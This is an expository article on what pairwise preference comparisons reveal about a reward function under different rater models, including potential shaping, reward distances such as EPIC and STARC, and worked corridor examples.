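# What pairwise comparisons reveal about a reward function under different models of the rater

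## What does it mean for comparisons to identify a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each move the agent makes. In a video game, that number can be the points scored. Nobody has a good rule for scoring how well an agent cleans a table or how helpfully it answers a question, so researchers often learn one from people. They repeatedly show a person, the rater, two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better, then fit a reward function that accounts for the answers.

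*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method works on fairly complex tasks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds per answer on average. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks. Developers of language models now collect the same kind of data by having people compare two replies to one prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the statistics of that practice.

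A fitted reward function can match every answer a rater gives and still differ from the reward function behind those answers. The problem of identification is to determine how much the two can differ even with unlimited answers. Neither more data nor a better learning program can remove this ambiguity. Its size depends on what the rater judges, how the rater's mistakes arise, and which pairs the rater sees. Whether it matters depends on how much of the reward function one needs to recover.

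### States, rewards and values

The standard description of a task is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in a state s, and the environment moves to a next state s' with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The reward function R(s,a,s') assigns a number to each such transition. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Some tasks have terminal states, after which the agent receives no more reward.

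A trajectory is a whole run of the process, and a segment is a finite stretch of one: states and actions in order. The return of either is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every state. V*(s) is that highest expected return from s, and Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Its size is the expected return lost by taking a instead of a best action.

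For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor with an exit at one end and receives a reward of −1 per step, with no discounting (γ = 1). From a cell d steps from the exit, the optimal policy is to walk straight out, so V* = −d. A step towards the exit has an optimal advantage of 0. A step away leaves the agent d + 1 steps from the exit, so Q* = −1 − (d + 1) = −d − 2 and A* = −2, which accounts for the wasted step and the step needed to undo it.

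### The score and the error rule

A rater model is an assumption about how a rater's choice between two segments depends on their reward function. It consists of a score for each segment and a rule that turns a pair of scores into the probability that the rater chooses one segment over the other.

The usual score is the return within the segment, and a rater model that uses it is called a return model. Christiano and colleagues used this score, undiscounted, and most later work followed them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret instead, which is the sum of the optimal advantages A* along the segment, with the sign reversed. A segment has zero regret when every decision in it was optimal, and in a regret model the rater favours the segment with less regret. Luck does not affect this score, because A* is an expectation.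 If buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision, a regret model scores it as equally bad whether or not the ticket wins, whereas a return model gives the winning ticket a high score. However, a regret model makes a stronger assumption about people, because it requires them to recognise optimal behaviour.

Knox and colleagues also tested a score between these two, the return within the segment plus the value of the state where it ends. In this bootstrapped-return model, the rater includes an estimate of what will follow the segment but does not adjust for where it began.

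The three scores can disagree about a single pair. For example, segment A in the corridor might start six steps from the exit and move two steps towards it, while segment B starts one step from the exit and moves two steps away.

| Score the rater judges by | Segment A | Segment B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret, sign reversed | 0 | −4 | 98% |
| Return plus value of the final state | −6 | −5 | 27% |

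The percentages require an error rule as well as a score. Here it is Boltzmann noise,

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B))),

with β = 1. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the scaled difference. Equal scores give 50%, and the larger β is, the more reliably the rater picks the higher score.

In this literature, "Boltzmann comparisons" often means both that raters score options by return and that their errors are logistic. This causes confusion, because the formula doesn't specify what the score measures. Knox and colleagues derive it for an arbitrary score and then use either return or regret, so their two main models differ only in the score.

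The error rule can also vary. Noiseless comparisons always favour the higher score. Christiano and colleagues mixed Boltzmann noise with a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people keep making some mistakes even when one segment is much better. Under that rule, no segment wins more than 95% of the time. In an older approach, the rater sees each item's true score plus a random error and picks whichever looks higher. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* how the distribution of these errors determines the choice rule. If a perception is the average of many small stimuli, the errors are Gaussian and the choice rule uses the normal cumulative distribution function instead of the logistic function. If it is the largest of many stimuli, the rule is logistic.

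### What three items reveal

Score differences can be inferred from choice rates without a decision process. Suppose a rater with Boltzmann noise and β = 1 compares three items, X, Y and Z. The log-odds of each choice then equal the difference in scores. If the rater picks X over Y in 73% of trials, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so X scores about 1 more than Y. If the rater also picks Y over Z in 73% of trials, Y scores about 1 more than Z. The odds of X over Z must then be about 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3, which is a choice rate of 88%.

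Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit these answers, and so do 102, 101 and 100. No further comparison among the three items can separate the two sets, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The data therefore determine the differences but not the zero point, which statisticians set by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conventions, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one chosen item at zero. Christiano and colleagues likewise rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero, and remarked that the comparisons left the position of the rewards underdetermined. If β is unknown, the unit is also undetermined, since doubling every score and halving β changes no probability.

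The 88% is a prediction that can fail. If the rater picked X over Z only 60% of the time instead, no set of scores would fit under Boltzmann noise. But this check does little to distinguish one smooth error rule from another. Gaussian errors of equal size predict 89% for the same pair, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two rules usually give very similar fits in practice. Removing the noise makes a much larger difference. If the rater always picks X over Y and Y over Z, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit no better than 50, 1 and 0, so the comparisons identify neither the gaps between scores nor the zero point.

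This reasoning dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to place things such as handwriting specimens on a scale from the proportions of judgments in favour of each, using Gaussian errors. He noted that the origin of the scale was arbitrary. Later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he called its unit "frankly subjective" but valued the method for its formal checks of consistency, of which the 88% is an example. Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version for chess players at about the same time as Thurstone's 1927 paper. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it now carries their names. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. Separately, in 1998, Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which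 infers a reward function from demonstrations of expert behaviour. By 2012 several groups were learning from comparisons of trajectories, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined the Bradley–Terry formula with deep neural networks.

### Two definitions of identifiability

The same move can occur in many segments, so the scores of different segments can have parts in common. Comparisons of segments can therefore reveal more about a reward function than comparisons of three unrelated items reveal about those items. We need a definition to say precisely what the comparisons leave undetermined.

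*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of the ambiguity that a source of data leaves about a reward function. It treats the source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns everything an unlimited supply of data would show. For noisy comparisons, that is the exact choice probability for every permitted pair. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class when f(R₁) = f(R₂). Every reward function belongs to exactly one class, and the paper calls this division into classes the invariance partition of f. The ambiguity is the class that contains the true reward function, since unlimited data identify that class but cannot distinguish between its members.

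With three items and a known β, each class under Boltzmann noise is a line containing one triple of scores and every triple you get by adding the same number to all three. Noiseless comparisons produce only thirteen classes, one for each way of ranking three items with ties allowed.

Classes of reward functions are easier to describe by the transformations that keep a reward function in its class. The data identify R up to a set T of transformations if f(R₁) = f(R₂) exactly when some transformation in T turns R₁ into R₂. Applying a transformation in T therefore never changes the data, and any other change to the reward function does. In the three-item case, T consists of the constant shifts, which add the same number to all three rewards. In a decision process, T may also include potential shaping, which adds terms that largely cancel along a trajectory, and successor redistribution, which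 moves reward among the possible next states while keeping its expected value.

The same device can describe what a reward function is used for. Let g map a reward function to whatever one wants from it, such as the set of optimal policies. The data suffice for that purpose when every class of f lies inside a single class of g, because the learner can then pick any reward function compatible with the data and get the same value of g. Even a large ambiguity in the reward function can therefore be harmless for one purpose while making the data insufficient for another.

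Knox and colleagues define identifiability in terms of optimal policies. They imagine a dataset that contains every pair of segments of a fixed length n, each pair infinitely often, with answers drawn from the rater model. The learner knows how the environment behaves but not the reward function or the discount factor, and chooses the combination of the two that best fits the answers. The rater model is identifiable if, for every length n and every task, every best-fitting combination has the same set of optimal policies as the true one.

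### Why the verdicts on the return model differ

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of return with Boltzmann noise determine the reward of every move that can occur. Knox and colleagues prove that the return model is not identifiable in general, with or without noise, and that the regret model is. Both results are correct, and they seem to conflict mostly because the two groups define identifiability differently.

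Whether comparisons identify a reward depends most on which pairs of segments are permitted. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between segments of any length, including an empty segment, whose return is zero. In the corridor example, adding 2 to the reward of every step changes it from −1 to +1, so an optimal agent keeps walking and avoids the exit instead of heading for it. A rater who judges by return answers exactly as before when two segments have the same number of rewarded steps, because the added amounts cancel. But with β = 1, the rater prefers a single step to the empty segment 27% of the time when the reward per step is −1 and 73% of the time when it is +1. Comparing one step with two would reveal the change just as well. Knox and colleagues exclude all such pairs by fixing the segment length.

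Another difference is that Skalse and colleagues take the discount factor γ as known and strictly below 1, while Knox and colleagues leave it for the learner to infer. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 now, or get nothing now and 3 one step later. With γ = 0.5 the delayed reward is worth 1.5, so the agent should take the 2; with γ = 0.9 it is worth 2.7, so the agent should wait. A rater who compares single moves by return sees rewards of 2, 0 and 3 in either case and gives the same answers, so the learner can't tell from them whether the agent should wait. The return model therefore fails Knox and colleagues' test at length 1, even though the rater's answers determine every difference in reward.

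Where the rater makes no errors the dispute disappears: on both accounts, noiseless comparisons of return can leave the optimal policy open.

Knox and colleagues' test is also the more lenient of the two in one respect, since it accepts any reward function with the right optimal policies. A rater model can therefore pass while the reward function's values remain largely undetermined. Passing guarantees nothing about a changed environment, where those values may favour different actions. The partition is more general and can express Knox and colleagues' test as a special case if its classes contain pairs of a reward function and a discount factor instead of reward functions alone.

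The equal-length assumption, however, better describes the data that people actually collect. Christiano and colleagues used clips of the same length in each pair, and raters are seldom asked whether a clip is better than nothing. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their strong result depends on such flexible comparisons. With ordinary equal-length clips and a rater who judges by return, the comparisons often can't fix the zero point of the reward, which determines whether the agent in the corridor leaves or stays, so it has to come from another source.

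## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Some ambiguity in a reward function doesn't affect behaviour. In the corridor, the agent still walks to the exit if we double every reward, but it stays inside if we add 2 to the reward for every step. To judge whether the ambiguity left by a kind of comparison matters, we need to know which changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged.

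### Potential shaping

The best-known harmless change began as a training aid. Agents learn slowly when reward comes only at the end of a task, so designers add bonuses for progress. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave such bonuses to a simulated cyclist, which learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly. The corridor would have the same fault if each step towards the exit earned a bonus of 3. A step away earns −1 and the step back earns −1 + 3 = 2, so the agent gains 1 each time it repeats the pair.

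Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and found a form that is safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for terminal states. Potential shaping then changes the reward to

R₂(s,a,s') = R₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Along a segment through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted additions are

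[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step changes the discounted return over n steps by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the terms for the states in between cancel. Over a whole trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains, because either the trajectory reaches a terminal state, where Φ is zero, or it continues forever and γⁿ goes to zero. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this changes every policy's return by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same. V*(s) and Q*(s,a) both fall by Φ(s), so the optimal advantage A* doesn't change.

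In the undiscounted corridor, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the exit. The reward for a step towards the exit rises from −1 to 0, and the reward for a step away falls to −2. These are the optimal advantages from the previous section. The agent gets immediate feedback on every step, and it gains nothing from the shaping on a trip that returns to where it started.

If Φ has the same value k in every starting state, the shaping is called k-initial. It then lowers the return of every full trajectory by k.

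Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the optimal policies in some task. So the only changes sure to preserve the optimal policies in every environment are potential shaping and positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Someone who knows the environment can safely make other changes too.

### Redistribution, masking and changes of order

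Successor redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps their expected value. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and earns 4 in one and 0 in the other. Replacing those rewards with 2 and 2, or with 10 and −6, keeps the mean at 2. The agent chooses only the action, so no policy's expected return changes. The return of an individual trajectory can change, which matters if a rater judges trajectories by how they turned out.

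A mask lets the rewards of a chosen set of moves take any values. Masking impossible moves is a special case of successor redistribution, because a move with probability zero contributes nothing to the expected value. A move is unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state can contain it. Masking unreachable moves has no effect on what the agent does, but it may change which action is best in a state the agent never visits, so Skalse and colleagues do not count it among the changes that preserve the full set of optimal policies.

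A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps rewards in the same order, equal rewards equal and zero at zero, but it can still change the best policy. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 now, or 2 now and 2 one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second option is worth 3.8, so the agent should choose it. Raising the 3 to 5 keeps the rewards in the same order but makes the first option better.

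### The constant shift

In a discounted task that never ends, a constant shift of c is a case of potential shaping. Set Φ = −c/(1−γ) in every state, and the shaping term becomes

γΦ − Φ = −(1−γ)Φ = c

For example, if γ = 0.9 and c = 2, then Φ is −20 and the shaping adds 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 to the reward for each move. Every policy's return rises by 20. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) assume tasks of this kind in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, so they can treat constant shifts as harmless.

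When an episode can end early, the argument fails for the move that ends it. The potential must be zero in a terminal state, so shaping with Φ = −20 elsewhere would add 20 to that move, whereas a constant shift of 2 adds only 2. The shift is therefore equivalent to harmless shaping plus a penalty of 18 for ending the episode. The penalty equals the extra reward the agent gives up by ending the episode, 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18, or γc/(1−γ) for a shift of c.

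In the corridor with γ = 0.9, an agent three steps from the exit can walk out for a return of −2.71 or stay inside forever for −10. Adding 2 to the reward for each step changes these returns to +2.71 and +10, so the agent should now stay. Adding less than 1 would keep the reward for each step negative, and walking out would still be best. Adding exactly 1 would make every reward zero and every policy optimal.

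Knox and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy when all trajectories from a given state have the same length. They suggest this may partly explain why researchers so often give every episode a fixed number of steps. In tasks that stop at success or failure, trajectories can differ in length, so adding a constant can change the best policy.

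### Every change that keeps the optimal policies

For a known environment and discount factor, Skalse and colleagues characterise all the changes that keep the optimal policies. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when some function Ψ of states satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. The expectation is over the next state S'. A change from R₁ to such an R₂ is called an optimality-preserving transformation.

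Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. Every state has at least one action that is optimal under R₁, so at least one action reaches equality, and Ψ(s) is the largest value of the left-hand side in s. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, whose only solution when γ is below 1 is V* under R₂. The left-hand side is then Q* under R₂, so the actions that reach equality are the optimal actions under R₂. By assumption, they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, we can take Ψ to be V* under R₂.

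The theorem also shows how to build such reward functions. We can choose any value for each non-terminal state, set the rewards so that the optimal actions reach those values exactly, and let every other action fall short by any amount.

For example, suppose a corridor has two cells. In the near cell, the agent can leave or step back to the far cell. In the far cell, it can move to the near cell or stand still. Each move earns −1, and γ = 0.9. We then assign new values of 5 to the near cell and −3 to the far cell.

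| Move | Old reward | New reward | New reward + 0.9 × Ψ(next state) | Ψ(current cell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cell: leave | −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Near cell: step back | −1 | 7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Far cell: approach | −1 | −7.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Far cell: stand still | −1 | −2 | −4.7 | −3 |

Stepping back now gives a higher reward than leaving, and approaching the exit gives the lowest reward, but walking out is still the optimal policy from both cells.

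### The best policy and the ranking of the rest

The two reward functions in the table have the same best policy but differ in how much each mistake lowers expected return. Under the old one, stepping back lowers it by 1.71 and standing still by 0.81. Under the new one, the reductions are 0.7 and 1.7, respectively.

This matters because training often fails to find the best policy. Suppose the agent starts in either cell with equal probability, and training has produced two flawed policies. The "waiter" leaves if it starts in the near cell but stands still if it starts in the far one. The "shuttler" moves back and forth between the two cells, so it never leaves. Under the old reward, the waiter's expected return is −5.5 and the shuttler's is −10. Under the new reward, their expected returns are −7.5 and −2.5, so training on it would favour the shuttler.

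An agent that optimises imperfectly therefore needs a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, which is why Skalse and colleagues recommend preserving the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. Shaping and redistribution are also exactly the changes that preserve A*, so the ranking stays the same exactly when every optimal advantage is multiplied by the same positive number. In the two-cell corridor, the ranking changed because one optimal advantage shrank to less than half its size while the other doubled.

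Skalse and Abate also show that, unless a task has only one state with two actions, some pair of reward functions has the same optimal policies but different rankings.

### When is a data source precise enough?

A data source f is good enough for a use g, by the previous section's test, when every class of f lies inside a single class of g. Skalse and colleagues call this relation refinement. They write it as f ≤ g and say that f is no more ambiguous than g.

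We can also use refinement to compare two data sources or two quantities computed from a reward. If g can be computed from f, then f ≤ g, so processing data never removes ambiguity. The main quantities in this section form a chain, where each determines those below it.

| What two reward functions share | Exactly when they differ by |
|---|---|
| Q* | successor redistribution |
| A* | successor redistribution and potential shaping |
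| The ranking of all policies | successor redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling |
| The set of optimal policies | an optimality-preserving transformation |

To test a rater model against this chain, we find the changes to the reward that leave all the rater's choice probabilities the same. If all these changes are in the third row, the comparisons determine the ranking of policies. If some are outside the fourth row, even unlimited comparisons may not identify an optimal policy.

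Not all sources can be ranked by how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. Redistribution changes the returns of full trajectories but not Q*. Potential shaping changes Q*, but it leaves those returns unchanged if the potential is zero in every starting state. Neither source therefore refines the other, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone.

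### Distances between reward functions

A learned reward function will rarely match the true one exactly, so it helps to measure how much they differ. Comparing the rewards move by move is misleading. In the two-cell corridor, the new rewards in the table differ from the old ones by up to 8 but preserve the optimal policy. A constant shift of 2 reverses the agent's goal, even though it makes a smaller difference on most moves.

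Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores potential shaping and positive scaling. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version,

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S, A and S' are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers R(s,a,s') by Φ(s), it lowers R(s,A,S') by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the two. The other terms remove the effects of Φ(s') and of a constant shift. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of moves and returns √((1−ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition.

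One of their examples compares two reward functions on a three-by-three grid that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for one takes a detour around a cliff and the optimal policy for the other does not. Training an agent on the non-slippery grid would not reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

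Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which here means the expected return, under the true reward, that an agent loses by following a worse policy. An agent that optimises R_B instead of the true reward R_A loses at most

16K‖R_A‖₂/(1−γ) × EPIC distance,

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K is large when the sampled moves poorly cover the moves that the two optimal policies make.

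The sample's coverage mattered in their maze experiments. A reward function learned from simulated comparisons was at a distance of about 0.07 from the true one, and the policy trained on it earned −5.6, against −5.2 for the true reward. Two functions learned by inverse reinforcement learning were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies earned −27 and −31. But the researchers built another function that matched the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited place, where the reward was too high. Its distance was only 0.02 on moves sampled from a random policy, yet the policy trained on it earned −30. Adding moves from an expert policy to the sample raised the distance to 0.40.

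EPIC's standard version can also require rewards for moves that are impossible in the environment, and a learned function may be badly wrong about those moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DARD, a distance that uses the environment's transition probabilities. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to samples that contain few of the possible moves.

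Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC does not ignore successor redistribution, so it can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank every policy identically. They also argue that its bound uses the wrong scale. Rewards can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return, and a small loss may then be most of what was at stake. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances remove redistribution as well as shaping, divide out the scale, and measure what remains. One way to do the first step is to pick any policy π and replace each reward with

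E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

the advantage of action a over following π, where V^π is the expected return of π.

In the two-cell corridor, with walking out as π, the advantages of stepping back and standing still are −1.71 and −0.81 under the old reward, and −0.7 and −1.7 under the new reward in the table. The other two moves have advantages of zero. Scaling each pair to length 1 and halving the distance between them gives a STARC distance of 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant shift to +1 per step makes the advantages 1.71 and 0.81, exactly opposite to the old ones, so the distance is 1.

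If d is a STARC distance and R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then moving from π₁ to π₂ loses, under R₁, at most

U × (best return − worst return) × d,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen STARC distance. The returns are also measured under R₁. Moving from the waiter to the shuttler, for example, loses 4.5 out of a possible range of 8.55. A matching lower bound guarantees that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same product. The distance is therefore small exactly when the worst possible loss is small. It is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically. Any two distances with both bounds differ by at most constant factors.

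EPIC has no such lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can have one across all environments, because the loss is always zero in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this limit by measuring distance relative to one environment and discount factor, so a small STARC distance in one environment is weak evidence of a small distance in another.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Distances estimated from samples are less reliable in absolute terms. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9 instead of 0, probably because the calculation adds up the sampling noise. The estimates still ranked the test functions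 in the expected order.

Skalse and Abate measure ambiguity as the largest distance between two reward functions that fit the same data. In the corridor, comparing the returns of equal-length trajectories cannot distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1 per step, so this measure takes its maximum value of 1.

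## What do noisy comparisons of return reveal?

Suppose a rater judges segments by their return and makes Boltzmann errors. The rater errs more often when two returns are close, so the error rate carries information about the size of the gap. If the rater chooses segment A over segment B with probability P, and the two returns are G_A and G_B, the odds P/(1 − P) equal exp(β(G_A − G_B)). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

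G_A − G_B = (1/β) × ln(P/(1 − P))

Inverting the logistic function gives exactly one difference in return for each choice rate, so unlimited answers about a pair determine that difference and nothing else.

A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so each pair of segments gives one linear equation with the rewards as unknowns. The ambiguity is the set of reward functions that solve all the equations, and its size depends on which segments the rater may compare.

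### How much data the inversion needs

Choice rates close to 0% or 100% are hard to convert into gaps in return. When β = 1, a gap of 3 gives a choice rate of 95.3% and a gap of 4 gives 98.2%. With a gap of 6, the rater picks the worse segment about once in 400 answers. A few hundred answers about such a pair show which return is higher but reveal little about the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows every choice probability exactly, and they warn that their results depend heavily on this assumption and on the precise form of the errors.

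Real datasets often contain only one answer per pair. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that the best fit to such data could in principle push the learned reward differences towards infinity, since larger differences make the observed answers more likely. In practice, neural networks give similar items similar scores, which keeps the differences finite.

Their simulations suggest that, in small datasets, much of the information about the sizes of score differences comes from this smoothness. They trained small networks on 50 simulated comparisons and measured the correlation between the true and learned sizes. The correlation averaged 0.53 over 100 runs, both when the simulated raters made Boltzmann errors and when they made none. Error rates can't have supplied the information in the second case, so the networks must have inferred the sizes from the pattern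 of choices across items. The theorems below describe what error rates would add with unlimited data.

### A sloping corridor

A small example shows how the result depends on which comparisons are permitted. It uses the two-cell corridor from the previous section, but the floor now slopes up towards the exit, so moving from the far cell to the near cell earns −3. The other three moves (leaving from the near cell, stepping back to the far cell, and standing still in the far cell) still earn −1. The agent starts in the far cell, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1.

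Walking out has a return of −3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −3.9. Standing still forever has a return of −10, so the best policy is to walk out.

### Segments of any length

The empty segment has a return of zero, so comparing a single move with it gives that move's reward. In the sloping corridor, the rater prefers the climb to the empty segment 4.7% of the time, so the climb's reward is ln(0.047/0.953), or about −3. The rater prefers each of the other moves to the empty segment 27% of the time, so their rewards are about −1.

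This calculation is the whole proof of Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3.8. If the rater compares all possible segments, of every length, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every possible move, but not of impossible moves, because no possible segment contains one.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows γ, but the learner can also infer it from these comparisons. Standing still twice has a return of −1 − γ. If the rater's answers show that this return is 1.9 lower than the empty segment's, γ must be 0.9.

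### Whole trajectories

Now suppose the rater sees only whole trajectories from the starting state. Walking straight out has a return of −3.9, and standing still once before walking out has a return of −4.51. The rater therefore prefers walking straight out 65% of the time.

A quite different reward function gives the same answers. If leaving earns −1, stepping back −10, the climb 7 and standing still 0, the two returns become 6.1 and 5.49, so their difference is still 0.61. The new rewards come from potential shaping with Φ = −10 in the far cell and Φ = 0 in the near one, which raises every trajectory's return by 10.

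Skalse and colleagues prove that only potential shaping can change the rewards of reachable moves without changing the answers.

1. Suppose R₁ and R₂ fit the same comparisons. Comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory gives all the returns up to a common constant. Replacing R₁ with R₂ therefore lowers every return by the same amount, k.
2. Take a state s that the agent can reach, and fix a route to it. Trajectories that follow this route and then diverge have the same rewards up to s. The return from s onwards must therefore fall by the same amount however the trajectory continues. Call this amount Φ(s).
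3. In a starting state the route is empty, so Φ(s) = k. In a terminal state all later rewards are zero, so Φ(s) = 0.
4. The reward of a move from s to s' is the return from s onwards minus γ times the return from s' onwards. The first return falls by Φ(s) and the second by Φ(s'), so the reward changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Theorem 3.9 states that comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable moves. Theorem 3.7 covers a learner who is told the exact return of every trajectory. That learner also knows the common constant, so k must be zero, and the reward is determined up to potential shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state and the same mask.

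In the sloping corridor, Theorem 3.9 leaves Φ free in both cells, so the four rewards are determined only up to two free numbers. This large ambiguity doesn't affect what an optimal agent does, because potential shaping preserves every optimal advantage and the agent never makes an unreachable move.

Comparisons of whole trajectories also reveal a constant shift in the reward whenever the shift would be harmful. Adding 2 to every reward in the sloping corridor changes the return to −0.1 for the faster route and 0.91 for the slower one, which collects the extra reward one more time. The rater would then choose the slower route 73% of the time instead of 35%. In a discounted task that never ends, a constant shift would not change the rater's answers, but there it is a harmless case of potential shaping.

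### Segments of equal length

Suppose instead that the rater compares segments of two moves, none of which continues past the exit. Climbing and leaving has a return of −3.9, and standing still twice has a return of −1.9, so the rater chooses climbing and leaving 12% of the time. Adding 2 to every reward changes the returns to −0.1 and 1.9, and the rater still chooses climbing and leaving 12% of the time. But standing still forever now has a return of +10, so the agent should never leave.

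The same cancellation occurs whenever both segments have the same number of moves, n, because adding c to every reward raises both returns by c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹). Knox and colleagues prove for undiscounted tasks that the shift leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, and the same argument works with discounting. But the shift can change which policy is best. In the sloping corridor, walking out remains the best policy only if c is below about 0.75.

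Skalse and colleagues leave open what the comparisons reveal in general when the rater may compare only segments of certain lengths. For a single fixed length and γ below 1, a short argument shows that the comparisons leave little undetermined besides the shift.

Suppose two reward functions fit the same answers about all segments of n moves. Their difference then has the same discounted total on every segment. Let E be this difference minus a constant, chosen so that E's discounted total on every segment is zero. Sliding a segment forward by one move drops its first move x₀ and adds a new last move xₙ. E totals zero on both segments, so E(x₀) = γⁿE(xₙ). If E(x₀) were not zero, E would have to grow by a factor of 1/γⁿ every n moves. It can't grow forever in a task with finitely many distinct moves, so E(x₀) = 0 for any move x₀ after which the agent can carry on indefinitely.

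In the sloping corridor, this covers every move except leaving, and comparisons that include "climb, then leave" cover leaving. The constant shift is therefore the only ambiguity.

### Segments that end early

The shift can't be detected only if both segments contain the same number of rewarded moves. An episode that ends after one move can still count as a two-move segment if we add an empty step with a reward of zero. In the sloping corridor, leaving and then doing nothing has a return of −1, compared with −1.9 for standing still twice, so the rater prefers leaving 71% of the time. Adding 2 to the reward for each move changes the returns to 1 and 1.9, and the rater then prefers leaving only 29% of the time.

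Knox and colleagues used such pairs when they collected human judgments. They suspected that the pairs would help determine the penalty for a move, and only later recognised the general problem with constant shifts. In their experiments on grid worlds where episodes can end early, the return model did "catastrophically" badly when training left out the zero-reward steps after the end of an episode. This happened with both simulated and human preferences, so the missing zero point is also a problem in practice.

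### Single moves

Comparisons of single moves reveal nothing about the discount factor γ. In the sloping corridor, the rater prefers the climb to standing still 12% of the time whether γ is 0.9 or 0.5. But with γ = 0.5, the return is −3.5 for walking out and −2 for standing still forever, so an agent in the far cell should stay there. Knox and colleagues conclude that someone must supply γ along with the data.

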